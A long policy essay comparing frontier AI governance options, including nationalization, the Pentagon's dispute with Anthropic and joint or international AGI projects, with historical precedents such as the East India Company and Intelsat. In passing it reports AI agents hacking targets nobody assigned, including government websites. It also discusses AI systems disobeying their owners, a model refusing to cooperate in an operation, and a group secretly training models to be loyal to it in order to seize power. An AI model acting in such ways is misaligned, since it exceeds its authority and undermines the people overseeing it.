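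Human mistakes contributed to some of these incidents, and agents being tested for hacking are more likely to hack than most other agents. But nobody had told the agents to attack these targets, and the companies involved are among the most capable in the field.

The incidents affect whether foreign states will hold the home state responsible. Britain paid for the damage done by the *Alabama*, a warship built by a private British yard. If an American company's AI agents entered a foreign government's systems, that government could likewise demand compensation from Washington, and its case would be stronger if the company was working closely with American agencies at the time. China may assume such ties without waiting for proof. The Cairo Review reports that Chinese analysts already see the presence of Anthropic's engineers at the NSA as evidence that the state controls the laboratories.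 They could easily mistake an accident in a company's test for an American attack.

Frontier AI does not match any column of the table. It is closest to the military contractors in the government's need for private suppliers, and closer to the East India Company in the small number of companies. It could cause complaints abroad, as privateering did, but frontier AI has no equivalent of Britain's navy or its favorable position relative to its rivals.

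### Four objections to the comparison

The most obvious difference is that people can copy model weights. When the Crown took over a fort, the Company no longer had it. But weights are a file, so a thief or a departing employee could take a copy while the owner kept the original.

But privateering was also easy to reproduce, since many shipowners could arm a merchant vessel. The Declaration of Paris worked by closing the ports where these ships sold their prizes, and left the ships themselves intact. Large AI models likewise need data centers, and The Cairo Review notes that frontier developers depend on a handful of cloud companies for training and deployment. Control over those companies could partly restrict AI developers, as control over ports restricted privateers. This approach suits the largest models but is weaker for models small enough to run on ordinary equipment. Even with that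 control, a government cannot recall a model file that thousands of people have downloaded, whereas it could cancel a letter of marque.

Other critics object that most uses of AI are civilian. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, rejects comparisons with nuclear weapons for this reason. He points out that his chips are used in video games, logistics and medical imaging, and says he recommends them to his family, which nobody would do with a nuclear weapon.

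Huang has a point about bombs, but the historical cases were also mostly commercial. Privateers were often merchant ships in peacetime, and the East India Company sold tea. Britain separated the company's trade from its role in government in 1833, and did the same with the Hudson's Bay Company in 1869. Separation is harder with AI because the same model can write software and find ways to break into it, whereas tea warehouses were already distinct from regiments. Anthropic tried to make the separation itself in 2026, when it limited Mythos to selected organizations and released Fable 5 to the public with safeguards. That separation depends heavily on the safeguards, and the government worried that users could get around them.

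Staff can also resign, so a state that takes over a company may not keep the people who work there. The White Mutiny supports this objection, although the Crown kept control of India without the men who went home. Staff who leave one company may stay in the same industry, as many of Blackwater's guards did. The state would keep the existing model, but it would still need researchers to build the next one. It might need fewer of them if Anthropic was right in June 2026 that models were getting closer to improving themselves without human help, but self-improvement brings its own dangers.

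The last objection is that an AI system may act against its owner's orders. A musket cannot, and laws about who may own muskets depend on that. The best reply is that the danger in the historical cases came from armed people, not from their weapons, and armed people often disobeyed. Privateers turned pirate, and sepoys shot their officers. A Hudson's Bay Company agent once fired across the bows of two British naval ships that had arrived at his fort, and their commander had to negotiate for permission to house his crew there.

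Governments could, however, offer such people pay, a pardon or a passage home, and could threaten them with prison. It is unclear what would replace these incentives for an AI agent, and many copies of one model may misbehave in the same way at the same time. A change of owner would not remove the problem either. The Crown took over the Company's European soldiers in 1858 and faced a mutiny among them within a year.

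## Nationalizing frontier AI companies

Of the four proposals for frontier AI, nationalization is closest to what Britain did in India in 1858. But people now use the word for anything from buying a whole company to holding a few percent of its shares, and some of these arrangements would leave the company's managers largely in control.

### Which forms count as absorption

A government can buy a company outright, or seize it and let the courts settle the compensation. Either way, the government becomes the employer, owns the model weights and decides what the company builds next. This counts as absorption if the government then runs the company itself. Absorption can be temporary. President Woodrow Wilson put America's telephone and telegraph lines under the Post Office in 1918, and they returned to private hands the next year, according to *Bernie Sanders wants Americans to own a piece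 of AI* (Gioino, 2026).

A controlling share, normally more than half of the votes, lets the government choose the board, and through the board the managers. Holding such a share amounts to absorption only if the government uses its votes to direct the company's work.

A government can take a minority stake in a company without absorbing it. In August 2025 the federal government agreed to take 9.9 percent of the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion. IBTimes UK's *Trump Floats US Government Stake in NVIDIA* reports that $5.7 billion of this was grant money the government had already awarded to Intel but not paid. Intel's managers still run the company. The "golden share" that the government obtained in US Steel the same year is a partial exception, because a golden share gives its holder a veto over certain decisions, however small the holding.

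The government can also control a company it owns no part of, through contracts, regulations, emergency powers or threats. This is not absorption either, even when the control is tight.

### The proposals and what became of them

At the start of June 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders made the most ambitious proposal, the American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act. It would impose a one-time 50 percent tax on the stock of the largest AI companies, payable in shares. A public fund would hold the shares and eventually pay dividends to Americans. Gioino reports that the public would also get voting rights and equal board seats, so the government could block decisions it considered harmful. Sanders argues that the companies built their models from the writing, code and conversations of millions of people and paid most of them nothing.

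The bill would give the state a veto but stop just short of absorption. With half of the board's votes, the government could stop the release of a model, but it could not order the company to build a different one unless the other directors agreed.

The tax was not in force when Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026. Like the privateering bills, Sanders's bill will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first. The new Democratic majorities should help a later version pass, though the president could veto it.

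A few days after Sanders's announcement, President Trump endorsed a milder idea. He told reporters that the government might take stakes in AI companies and make the public a partner "in this revolution", according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had first suggested the idea to Trump in early 2025. The talks were about companies voluntarily donating shares, with the returns going to household dividends or other public purposes (Ma (2026), in *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*). Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026) reported that OpenAI was willing to donate shares but Anthropic stayed out.

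By July the stake under discussion was 5 percent of OpenAI (Abdullahi, 2026, *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says*). At the company's latest valuation, that would be worth about $62 billion, or seven times what the government put into Intel. In late November, Mint's *‘Maybe I should do it’* still described the stake as something Altman had discussed. By then Trump was talking about the chipmaker Nvidia instead. He told CNBC he would have loved a stake in it but did not want to be sued, then told the New York Post it was "probably not too late".

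The government has had no trouble acquiring stakes elsewhere. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, puts the number of companies at 41, according to CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*, and a Cato analyst says the administration never asked Congress to approve the investments. In 2008, by contrast, Congress authorized the program the government used to prop up hundreds of banks. Analysts quoted in Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies* consider the legal authority for some of the new deals untested, but so far the government has needed only a willing company.

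A bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would first have officials study options that include "potential nationalization". The Cairo Review found the same phrase, applied to superintelligence, in a draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn, and reads it as an early sign of contingency planning. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill faces the same January deadline as Sanders's.

The security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders would nationalize OpenAI and Anthropic only if they failed as businesses. *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) proposes splitting each company in two. The research side would become a national laboratory under congressional oversight, and the data centers would become regulated utilities, like power or water companies. Executives and investors would get no generous exit, and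 researchers would have to accept civil-service pay or leave. Schneier and Sanders thought failure quite possible, because a frontier model loses most of its value within months and competitors give away models nearly as good.

Investors have kept funding both Anthropic and OpenAI since that proposal appeared in August. Anthropic (2026) announced in November that it had sold 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, for about $93.5 billion. OpenAI looks weaker. It raised $15 billion that month, half of what it had first sought, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Reportedly Raises $15B At $1.25 Trillion Valuation*. Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн* puts its adjusted operating loss for the third quarter at $10.9 billion on revenue of $10 billion. If investors stopped covering such losses, the closest precedent for nationalization would be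 the Dutch takeover of the bankrupt Dutch East India Company.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

For most of 2026 the Pentagon tried to dictate how the military could use Anthropic's AI model, Claude, without owning any of the company. Anthropic had signed a $200 million contract with the department in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The military used Claude in classified systems, and reportedly in the January 2026 operation that captured Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro (Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*).

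The two sides then disagreed over the terms. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* recounts that the Pentagon wanted Claude to be available for "all lawful uses". In February 2026 Anthropic refused a request from Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to drop its two exceptions, which covered mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

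Officials discussed using the Defense Production Act, which might have forced Anthropic to supply Claude on the government's terms. Hegseth instead shut the company out. He announced that Anthropic was a "supply chain risk", a label the government normally applies to companies with ties to foreign adversaries, and issued the formal determination four days later, on March 3. Anthropic lost its military contracts, and the Pentagon told its contractors to stop using Claude in their work for the department. Anthropic says it has lost billions of dollars in business, but no court has checked that figure.

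Hegseth had relied on two statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts. One statute defines a supply chain risk as the danger that an "adversary" will compromise a sensitive system. On August 27 Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, ruled that the Pentagon had misused this statute. She also found that the Pentagon had violated the First Amendment because it had acted from "a desire to make a public example" of the company (quoted in Freedom Bunker, *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). Her permanent injunction still blocks the designation made under that statute.

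The other statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, covers risks from "any person". On September 25 a panel of the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation by two votes to one. That wording was decisive, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*.

The government had shown that Claude once refused to answer researchers' questions at an agency, and that Anthropic had objected to a possible military operation as a breach of its terms of use. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the judges thought it reasonable to worry that a model might refuse to cooperate during an operation and cause deaths. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought this statute also required malicious intent, which nobody had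 found.

By then the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could tamper with the model after delivery. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the court found it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory send updates. That would be true of almost any AI developer. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* concludes that the government may now be able to use a law associated with hostile suppliers against American companies whose restrictions hinder it.

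On October 13 Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona (2026), in *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Seventeen former national security officials supported the request, pointing out that Hegseth had announced his decision before his department completed the legally required review. The panel had agreed that the department skipped required steps but treated this as a harmless error. The government opposed a rehearing on November 18 (Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

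Two days later the request was still pending. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably take the case. Morse's reason is that the court has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018, but three cases are not much to base a forecast on.

The supply chain risk label has not made Anthropic drop its limits. On November 20, the day after Anthropic's stock market debut, the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, said on CNBC that the company was still a supply chain risk. He complained that its terms rule out battlefield management and weapons development. That goes well beyond the two exceptions Anthropic describes, so the two sides may not agree on what the dispute is about.

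Anthropic could afford to refuse because the Pentagon contract was worth a little over 1 percent of the $16.3 billion in revenue it reported for the first half of 2026, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). The government also weakened its own threat when the military used Anthropic's models in the war with Iran after the talks had collapsed. The government could stop buying Claude and keep contractors from using it, but neither step gave it the contract it wanted. The Defense Production Act might have given it that contract, but no court has ruled on whether the act reaches that far.

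### What a purchase would cost

Anthropic's shares closed at $97.17 on their first day of trading, November 19, 2026. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* puts the company's value at that price at $1.3 trillion on its existing shares, or $1.8 trillion fully diluted, which includes shares that employees and others have a right to receive later. A government buying the whole company would have to buy those shares too, so the larger figure is the better guide to the cost. OpenAI's valuation comes from its November funding round.

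| Company | Half | All |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $0.9 trillion | $1.8 trillion |
| OpenAI | $0.63 trillion | $1.25 trillion |
| Both | about $1.5 trillion | about $3 trillion |

Buying both would cost about fifteen times the $200 billion in research and development spending that Schneier and Sanders say Congress oversees, and roughly a hundred times what the government has put into all its company stakes since the start of 2025.

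These prices exclude the premium that shareholders usually want when someone buys a whole company. A 25 percent premium would add more than $750 billion. The prices also leave out Google, Meta and xAI, whose AI laboratories belong to much larger businesses. To take over one of these laboratories, the government would have to buy the whole group or force it to sell the laboratory.

A new owner would also take on the companies' spending commitments and operating losses. Anthropic has promised to spend nearly $900 billion on computing power from Amazon, Google and other partners, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026). At its third-quarter rate, OpenAI would need more than $40 billion a year to cover its operating losses.

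These figures could change quickly. The morning after Anthropic's debut, its shares traded near $88 before the market opened, cutting its fully diluted value by roughly $175 billion overnight. Serious talk of a takeover would move the price much further, up if investors expected a generous offer and down if they feared seizure. Parliament avoided this problem with the East India Company by fixing the shareholders' terms in 1833, long before the takeover.

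Sanders's tax would cost the Treasury nothing up front, since shareholders would give up about $1.5 trillion in stock from these two companies alone. But if the courts ruled that the tax was a seizure of property, the government could owe the shareholders that sum.

### Control by many smaller steps

The cost is one reason many writers expect "soft nationalization" instead. They argue that the government can get what it wants, such as a say over who can use a dangerous model, without owning a laboratory. It can choose narrower measures, including mandatory reports, resident inspectors, approval of large training runs and seats on the board, and add more as its worries grow.

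The Cairo Review expects the government to take control of frontier AI companies in stages. First the government would find out what the companies are doing. President Biden took a step toward this in 2023 when he used the Defense Production Act to make developers report safety tests and large computing clusters. Then the government would attach conditions to the release and use of certain models. Next it would bring the companies into its own work, with classified versions of their models and priority access to chips and electricity. The government would consider an outright takeover only if these measures failed or a crisis struck.

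Four developments could speed things up:

- A model crosses a widely accepted danger threshold, for instance in hacking or biology.
- Officials learn of a major advance too late, or cannot evaluate it themselves.
- The military comes to depend on frontier models.
- China makes a breakthrough or puts frontier models to military use in a way that threatens the American lead.

Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, thinks that nationalization has already begun, because he counts equity stakes, subsidies, export controls and government purchasing as part of it. He cites India, which may take a small stake in the developer Sarvam AI in return for public support. This definition is too broad to be much use, since it would make most arms manufacturers nationalized companies. It also obscures whether the state or the company makes the final decisions.

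As a forecast, though, soft nationalization matches much of what happened in 2026. In June the government set up voluntary reviews of new models before release, and it brought about temporary restrictions on access to Anthropic's Fable 5. The dispute over Claude matches less well, because months of pressure produced a stalemate and two lawsuits. Each measure needs a legal basis, and the courts accepted one of the two that Hegseth used and rejected the other.

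The British precedent for soft nationalization is Parliament's gradual tightening of control over the East India Company. The government took over only after a rebellion, so AI companies could also remain partly controlled for a long time. Ministers did not foresee the rebellion despite this control, and a government that approves every AI release might likewise know little about how a laboratory trains its models.

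### Objections to state ownership

The legal objection is strongest against Sanders's tax. Huddleston and DeHaven (2026), in *Government Ownership Isn’t the Answer to AI Anxiety*, an article for the Cato Institute, argue that the tax would probably violate the Fifth Amendment, which forbids the government to take private property without just compensation, and that calling it a tax would not help. But the amendment allows the government to take property if it pays for it, so the objection does not rule out a purchase.

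Huddleston and DeHaven also distrust donated stakes, because a company that needs federal contracts, permits and lenient antitrust officials may hand over shares out of fear. This is plausible given what happened to Anthropic.

Ownership would also give the government a conflict of interest. Officials might hesitate to enforce a safety rule that would lower the value of the government's shares, or might favor the government's company when awarding contracts. Reform of the East India Company came slowly while many MPs held its stock, which offers some support for this worry.

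Kalash proposes keeping any stake small and passive. A separate public fund would hold the shares, with few or no votes and no power over the models' outputs. The company would get no protection from regulators and no promise of a rescue. This would reduce the conflict considerably, but a fund without votes could not stop a company from releasing a dangerous model. It would share out the profits from AI and leave safety to regulators. Sanders wants votes in order to block harmful decisions, but those votes would bring back the conflict.

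Critics also doubt that officials would run AI development well. R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that markets discover which ideas work, whereas a government owner would have to choose in advance which companies and technical approaches to support. Huddleston and DeHaven point out that Yahoo and MySpace once looked like permanent winners.

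Schneier and Sanders answer that American national laboratories have done very well in fields like spaceflight and nuclear power, and that rival companies waste resources by training similar models at the same time. Both sides have good examples because they have different goals in mind. Competition is good at finding products that people want, while a public laboratory makes more sense for a few large, well-defined projects or for developing AI more slowly.

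David Sacks, who used to advise Trump on AI, is more worried about power. According to Ma, he warned that a government that owned AI could use it to rewrite history, watch Americans on a massive scale and make benefits depend on approved behavior. Supporters of public ownership can reply that a handful of executives already hold much of this power and voters cannot remove them. Anthropic's chief executive and his six co-founders own about 10 percent of the company.

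The Pentagon dispute supports Sacks's view on this point. Anthropic could refuse mass domestic surveillance because it was a separate company with its own lawyers. If the Pentagon had owned it, the refusal would have had to come from an official, a judge or Congress. A company's refusal is also weak protection, because the government can look for a less scrupulous supplier. Any plan for public ownership would therefore need legal limits on what the government may do with its own models, which Sanders's voting shares would not provide.

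### Would the staff come too?

Frontier AI meets some of the conditions that made absorption practical in India, since there are few companies and the government has no substitute for them. But no crisis has forced the government to act, and Congress has not agreed on a price in advance.

A full purchase would come closest to the act of 1858. Sanders's half share looks more like the Board of Control, which supervised the East India Company but left its directors in place. A donated stake of 5 percent has no counterpart in the Indian case, because it would transfer money but hardly any authority. The plan for failed companies would absorb them fully and be much cheaper, but it depends on a collapse that has not happened.

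The government would also have to keep the researchers after any takeover. Most of the soldiers who went home after the White Mutiny had much worse prospects than an AI researcher does. Unless the government bought every frontier developer at once, researchers who disliked their new employer could join a competitor within weeks.

Buying out employees' shares would make this worse. Anthropic's stock market listing is expected to make thousands of current and former employees millionaires on paper. If the government paid the market price, current employees would have that money in cash and lose one of their main reasons to stay. Civil-service salaries would hardly replace that incentive. Some would stay out of loyalty to the work, or because the government controlled the largest computers.

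Even if the best researchers left, the government would keep the model weights, but the model would soon be outdated, assuming Schneier and Sanders are right about how fast models lose their value.

A government that bought Anthropic would also need a licensing law or a ban to stop the company's former staff from starting another laboratory. Researchers who doubted that OpenAI would develop AI safely left it in 2021 and founded Anthropic, which investors now value more highly than OpenAI. The Crown did not face this problem in India, because discharged soldiers could not raise an army of their own.

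## A joint government project to build advanced AI

A joint government project starts as a new body, run by one state or several, whereas a nationalized company comes with its existing staff, models and debts. The project's founders have to decide what to do about the existing companies, which could join the project, supply it, compete with it or close to make room for it. Most published designs are for projects to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do any intellectual job as well as a very capable person.

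### Two American plans

The best-known plan is in "IV. The Project", part of *Situational Awareness*, a book-length essay that former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner published in June 2024. It is mainly a forecast that the US government will be running some kind of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. Aschenbrenner expected this because he could not imagine the government leaving superintelligence to a startup.

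Aschenbrenner expects cloud companies, AI laboratories and the government to form a joint venture, rather than literal nationalization. It might work through defense contracts like those of Boeing and Lockheed Martin. The laboratories would agree to merge "voluntarily" (the quotation marks are his), Congress would pay trillions of dollars for chips and electricity, and a core team of a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. He doesn't specify ownership shares or voting rules, but he suggests that the Senate should confirm the key officials, since Congress did not know about the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. Allies such as Britain, Japan and South Korea would join, and other countries would get peaceful benefits if they gave up their own projects. Once the danger had passed, companies could develop civilian uses, much as Boeing moved from bombers to the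 707 airliner.

Aschenbrenner argues that no private company could protect its model weights from Chinese spies, and that no chief executive should command what may become the world's most powerful weapon. He also thinks regulation would be too slow if AI began to improve substantially within weeks. His plan still gives companies a large role by military standards. As he notes, private firms make parts for nuclear weapons but may never possess a finished weapon.

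The political half of the forecast has done badly so far. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach found that by May 21, 2026, the laboratories had not merged, Congress had not approved the trillions Aschenbrenner had forecast, and no coalition of democracies had formed. Most of the technical forecasts were holding up, Dubach found. Aschenbrenner's main deadline has not passed, so he could still be right.

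In November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" for "racing to and acquiring" AGI. MeriTalk reported that this was the first of the commission's 32 recommendations. The commission stressed partnerships with companies but offered no specific investment strategy, according to *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI*. The recommendation leaves open who would own the resulting AGI, because the Manhattan Project was a government monopoly, while partnerships could mean little more than subsidies.

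### One laboratory for the world

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes the most drastic design, a single, highly secure international facility that would be the only place in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. States would found it by treaty, ideally with the United States and China among the leaders, and any country could join.

Member governments would order cloud companies to block any training run outside the joint project that used more than a set amount of computing. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest a limit of 10^24 calculations, or a trillion trillion. By outside estimates, OpenAI had already passed that limit with GPT-4, so the ban would have affected the leading developers immediately. Members would lower the limit as training methods became more efficient. They would also track specialized chips and refuse to export them to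 countries that did not join.

The facility would first try to build provably safe models as capable as existing ones, and would build more capable models only if it succeeded. Its researchers would work in separate groups on computers cut off from the internet. They would have to pass strict background checks and sign agreements not to work on similar projects after they left. These agreements would be easier to enforce than after a nationalization, because no rival could lawfully do the same work.

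Hausenloy and colleagues give no voting rule. *Taking control* (2023), a policy paper that adopts the plan, would let innovation go ahead once "world leaders and AI experts" had found it safe and beneficial. That standard is too vague for a body with the world's only advanced AI, because its members would need to know who could overrule whom. Open membership also conflicts with secrecy, as Hausenloy and colleagues acknowledge. They would let many countries join the ban and share its benefits but allow few people into the research. They leave aside whether states would agree to the plan.

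### The Intelsat model

A more detailed design takes its voting rules from the satellite network Intelsat. The philosopher William MacAskill and the researcher Rose Hadshar describe this precedent in *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025). Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI, published the report.

In 1960 AT&T, which handled almost all international telephone calls from the United States, told regulators that it planned a global satellite system. The government objected, partly because the system would mainly have served rich countries while Washington wanted influence in poor ones, and partly because officials did not want a company negotiating with foreign governments on its own. In 1962 Congress created COMSAT, a private company with a public mandate. Telecommunications carriers held half of its shares and the general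 public the other half, and the president appointed three of its fifteen directors.

Two years later the United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia founded Intelsat. Intelsat owned the satellites, COMSAT managed the system, and other companies competed for contracts to build it. Votes were based on expected use, which gave the United States 60.1 percent, and its share could never fall below 50.5 percent. On fourteen kinds of important decision, it needed a further 12.5 percent from other members. For some of these, the requirement dropped to 8.5 percent after 60 days of deadlock. Canada, Australia and Japan together held exactly 8.5 percent, so the Europeans alone could delay these decisions but not block them.

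Intelsat launched its first satellite in 1965 and covered the globe by 1969. The United States had won its strong position by promising to renegotiate later, and in 1973 a new agreement capped its vote at 40 percent and began moving management away from COMSAT.

MacAskill bases a proposal on this history in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). The nine founders of his "Intelsat for AGI" would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand and four countries that matter to the supply of chips: the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. He leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make it easier for China to join later.

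The United States would hold 52 percent of the shares and the other founders 15 percent between them. Another 10 percent would go to countries that follow the project's rules on frontier training, and later members and companies could buy the remaining 23 percent. Only countries would vote, so the United States could make ordinary decisions alone. Major decisions, such as whether to release a model's weights, would need two thirds of the votes and the consent of two thirds of the founders (six of the nine).

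The founders' separate consent matters because MacAskill does not settle how to count shares that carry no vote. If companies bought the whole 23 percent and only the other 77 percent counted, the American vote would rise to 67.5 percent, just over two thirds. Only the other founders could then stop the United States, by withholding their consent, but the draft treaty attached to the proposal omits that requirement.

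The project would hire one or more existing companies to build the AI, and would pay for training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than those companies could otherwise manage. Every founding country could shut down the project's data centers remotely. Each would also hold part of the encrypted model weights, so that no country could take the model for itself.

The draft treaty's rule for other training runs is closer to a license than to MAGIC's flat ban. Members would allow runs above 10^27 calculations, a thousand times the MAGIC limit, only with the project's approval. Inspectors would check that the resulting model could not do much to automate AI research.

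MacAskill thinks the US would gain money, talent and a secure supply of chips by joining. If it refused, allies could threaten to withhold chipmaking equipment or build a rival project. He admits that many of these threats are very unlikely today, but expects them to become more credible if governments believe that AGI is close.

Intelsat is a weaker precedent for AI when it comes to control. MacAskill and Hadshar note that the US government had a monopoly on rockets, so AT&T could not have put a satellite into orbit without its help. By contrast, private companies own almost all of today's AI chips. Armies also ran their own satellite networks alongside Intelsat, but they would want the same AI model as everyone else. US allies are in a stronger position than in the 1960s, because the United States depends on the Dutch company ASML for chipmaking machines and on Taiwan's TSMC for chips.

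A commenter on the forum version of *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* doubts that a project with many member countries could keep its technology from spreading. MacAskill's proposal to divide the model weights would partly address this, but it would not stop researchers from taking home what they had learned. In *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), Forethought calls the later papers work in progress and says it does not plan to develop most of them further.

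| Design | Who owns it | Who builds | Who decides | Private frontier developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner's project | A joint venture of companies and government | A merged team from the laboratories | US officials | Merge into the project |
| The commission's program | Not specified | Companies in partnership with government | Not specified | Stay in business |
| MAGIC | Member states | Its own researchers | Member states, with no voting rule | Stop above a computing limit |
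| Intelsat for AGI | Member states and investors | Companies under contract | Member states, by share | Need approval above a computing limit |

*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* argues that private companies should keep developing AGI under government rules, without a joint government project. Investors all over the world could own shares in these companies, with some protection against seizure. This would be much quicker to arrange than a joint project, and Anthropic has partly fit the model since its stock market listing in November 2026. But foreign shareholders would share in the profits without much say over how a government used the technology.

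### The Genesis Mission

By December 2026 no government had adopted any of these designs. The nearest American equivalent is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order in November 2025. The order put the Energy Department in charge of a national effort to use AI and fast computers to speed up research. The mission's director, Darío Gil, complains that people pay too much attention to the AI. He is quoted in FedScoop's *Energy Department to present early iteration of Genesis Mission platform this year* as saying that the point is "AI for something — for science, for engineering."

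The Genesis Mission centers on an online platform, which the Energy Department demonstrated in 2026. A researcher picks a model, generates an access key and starts work without waiting for a purchase order. FedScoop's *Energy Department demos Genesis Mission platform* reports that 278 teams from 342 institutions won awards that include access. The largest project will spend $60 million over three years on making nuclear facilities faster and cheaper to build.

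Private companies supply much of what these teams use. On October 8, 2026, Nvidia, AMD, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others committed $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits (Wilkinson, 2026, *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*). Anthropic took part even though the Pentagon still called it a supply chain risk. The companies' contribution was about fifteen times the $159 million in new project awards that the department announced the same day (Graham, 2026, *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives*).

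In late 2025 the department also announced nine large new computers at three national laboratories, the largest with 100,000 Nvidia chips. CSET, a technology policy center at Georgetown University, says companies will help pay for the machines in return for time on them.

A computer of that size could train a large model. But the department has announced no frontier model of its own, and the platform gives researchers access to models that companies have trained. The mission may still produce specialized scientific models, since Gil has talked about preparing data to train "next generation" AI. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) describes the October awards as advancing "Super Intelligence (SI) for science", but the budget is too small to achieve what that label suggests. Four technology companies planned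 over 4,000 times as much capital spending for 2026 as the new awards were worth.

Even this budget has caused friction. In November Gil disputed reports that his office was diverting other research money to Genesis (Zhang 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*).

### One Western project or several

In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (Forethought, 2024), Hadshar and Tom Davidson guess that merging Western countries' AGI efforts would probably do more harm than good, though they are very uncertain.

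A merger would reduce the pressure on Western companies to neglect safety in order to keep up with one another. Hadshar and Davidson expect this gain to be modest, because regulation could also slow the race, and rivals have reasons to examine one another's systems and publish safety research. The evidence from 2026 is mixed, since OpenAI paused training without a merger, but only after its agents had probed government websites. Supporters of a merger can reply that every extra project is another chance for somebody to build a dangerous system. Some people would also welcome the delays of a large bureaucracy.

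The effect on China is harder to judge. If the United States pooled its chips, it might get further ahead and have time to pause when its models became dangerous. But China might pool its own chips in response, or blockade Taiwan to slow the Americans down. A government that had founded the project to beat China would also find it hard to explain a pause to voters. The commission's recommendation, for example, makes "racing" part of the program's purpose.

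A single project would have fewer systems to protect and could get help from the intelligence agencies more easily, but it would also be a more tempting target. Aschenbrenner thinks only the government can keep Chinese spies out. Hadshar and Davidson answer that the government could protect several companies, or require them to protect themselves. They suspect that a merger would do more to protect model weights from less capable thieves than from China. They also say that they are not security experts, and much of their argument would fail if the government could protect only one project.

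Their main objection is that a merger would concentrate power. A single project would have no competitor with the skill to notice abuses and a reason to expose them. It would also have less need to sell its best models to the public and would work very closely with the White House. A small group might then use the project to seize power, for example by secretly training the models to be loyal to them. Its founders could write rules against this, but Hadshar and Davidson ask what would stop such a powerful project from ignoring them.

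Aschenbrenner also worries about a coup, but he expects it from a chief executive. He points out that Americans control nuclear weapons through courts, laws and a military chain of command, not by giving several companies their own arsenals. This is a good argument for public control of a finished weapon, but a weaker one for public control of AI, which the government would also use for ordinary administration and domestic policing.

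The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic supports Hadshar and Davidson's argument. If AI developers merged into a joint project, no separate company could refuse a government demand the way Anthropic did, and the government would have no other supplier to turn to.

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* raises the possibility that the first project to build AGI could become a de facto world government, if AI then improved quickly enough. This is one reason MacAskill prefers a coalition of democracies to a purely American project. He expects each member to insist on checks because it would fear the others.

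Supporters of a single project often say that one will emerge anyway, because training will become too expensive for more than one developer. Hadshar and Davidson reply that if AGI earned more than twice what it cost to train, two projects could split the revenue and both survive. Five American companies were still developing frontier models in late 2026, which supports their view so far.

They also suggest compromises. A central project could train and test the basic models, then share slightly weaker versions with companies, which would adapt and sell them. Or several companies could keep working separately but need a central body's approval before training a much more capable model.

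### Which designs need a ban

The Genesis Mission and the commission's program would leave private developers in business, like a state that built its own navy while still licensing privateers. Such a state had to pay for ships, but it did not have to ban or buy out anyone. In the 1690s France also lent royal ships to private raiders, much as the Energy Department will share its new computers with the companies that help pay for them.

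A public project that could match the companies would let the government restrict private developers and lose much less by doing so, just as the Royal Navy let Palmerston give up privateers. The Genesis Mission is not yet such a project, because it depends on the companies' models.

Under Aschenbrenner's plan, the laboratories would join the project by agreement, but the government would probably still have to force some to join or forbid them to continue. Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, so probably not every laboratory would volunteer. Even one company that stayed out could hire every researcher who disliked the merger.

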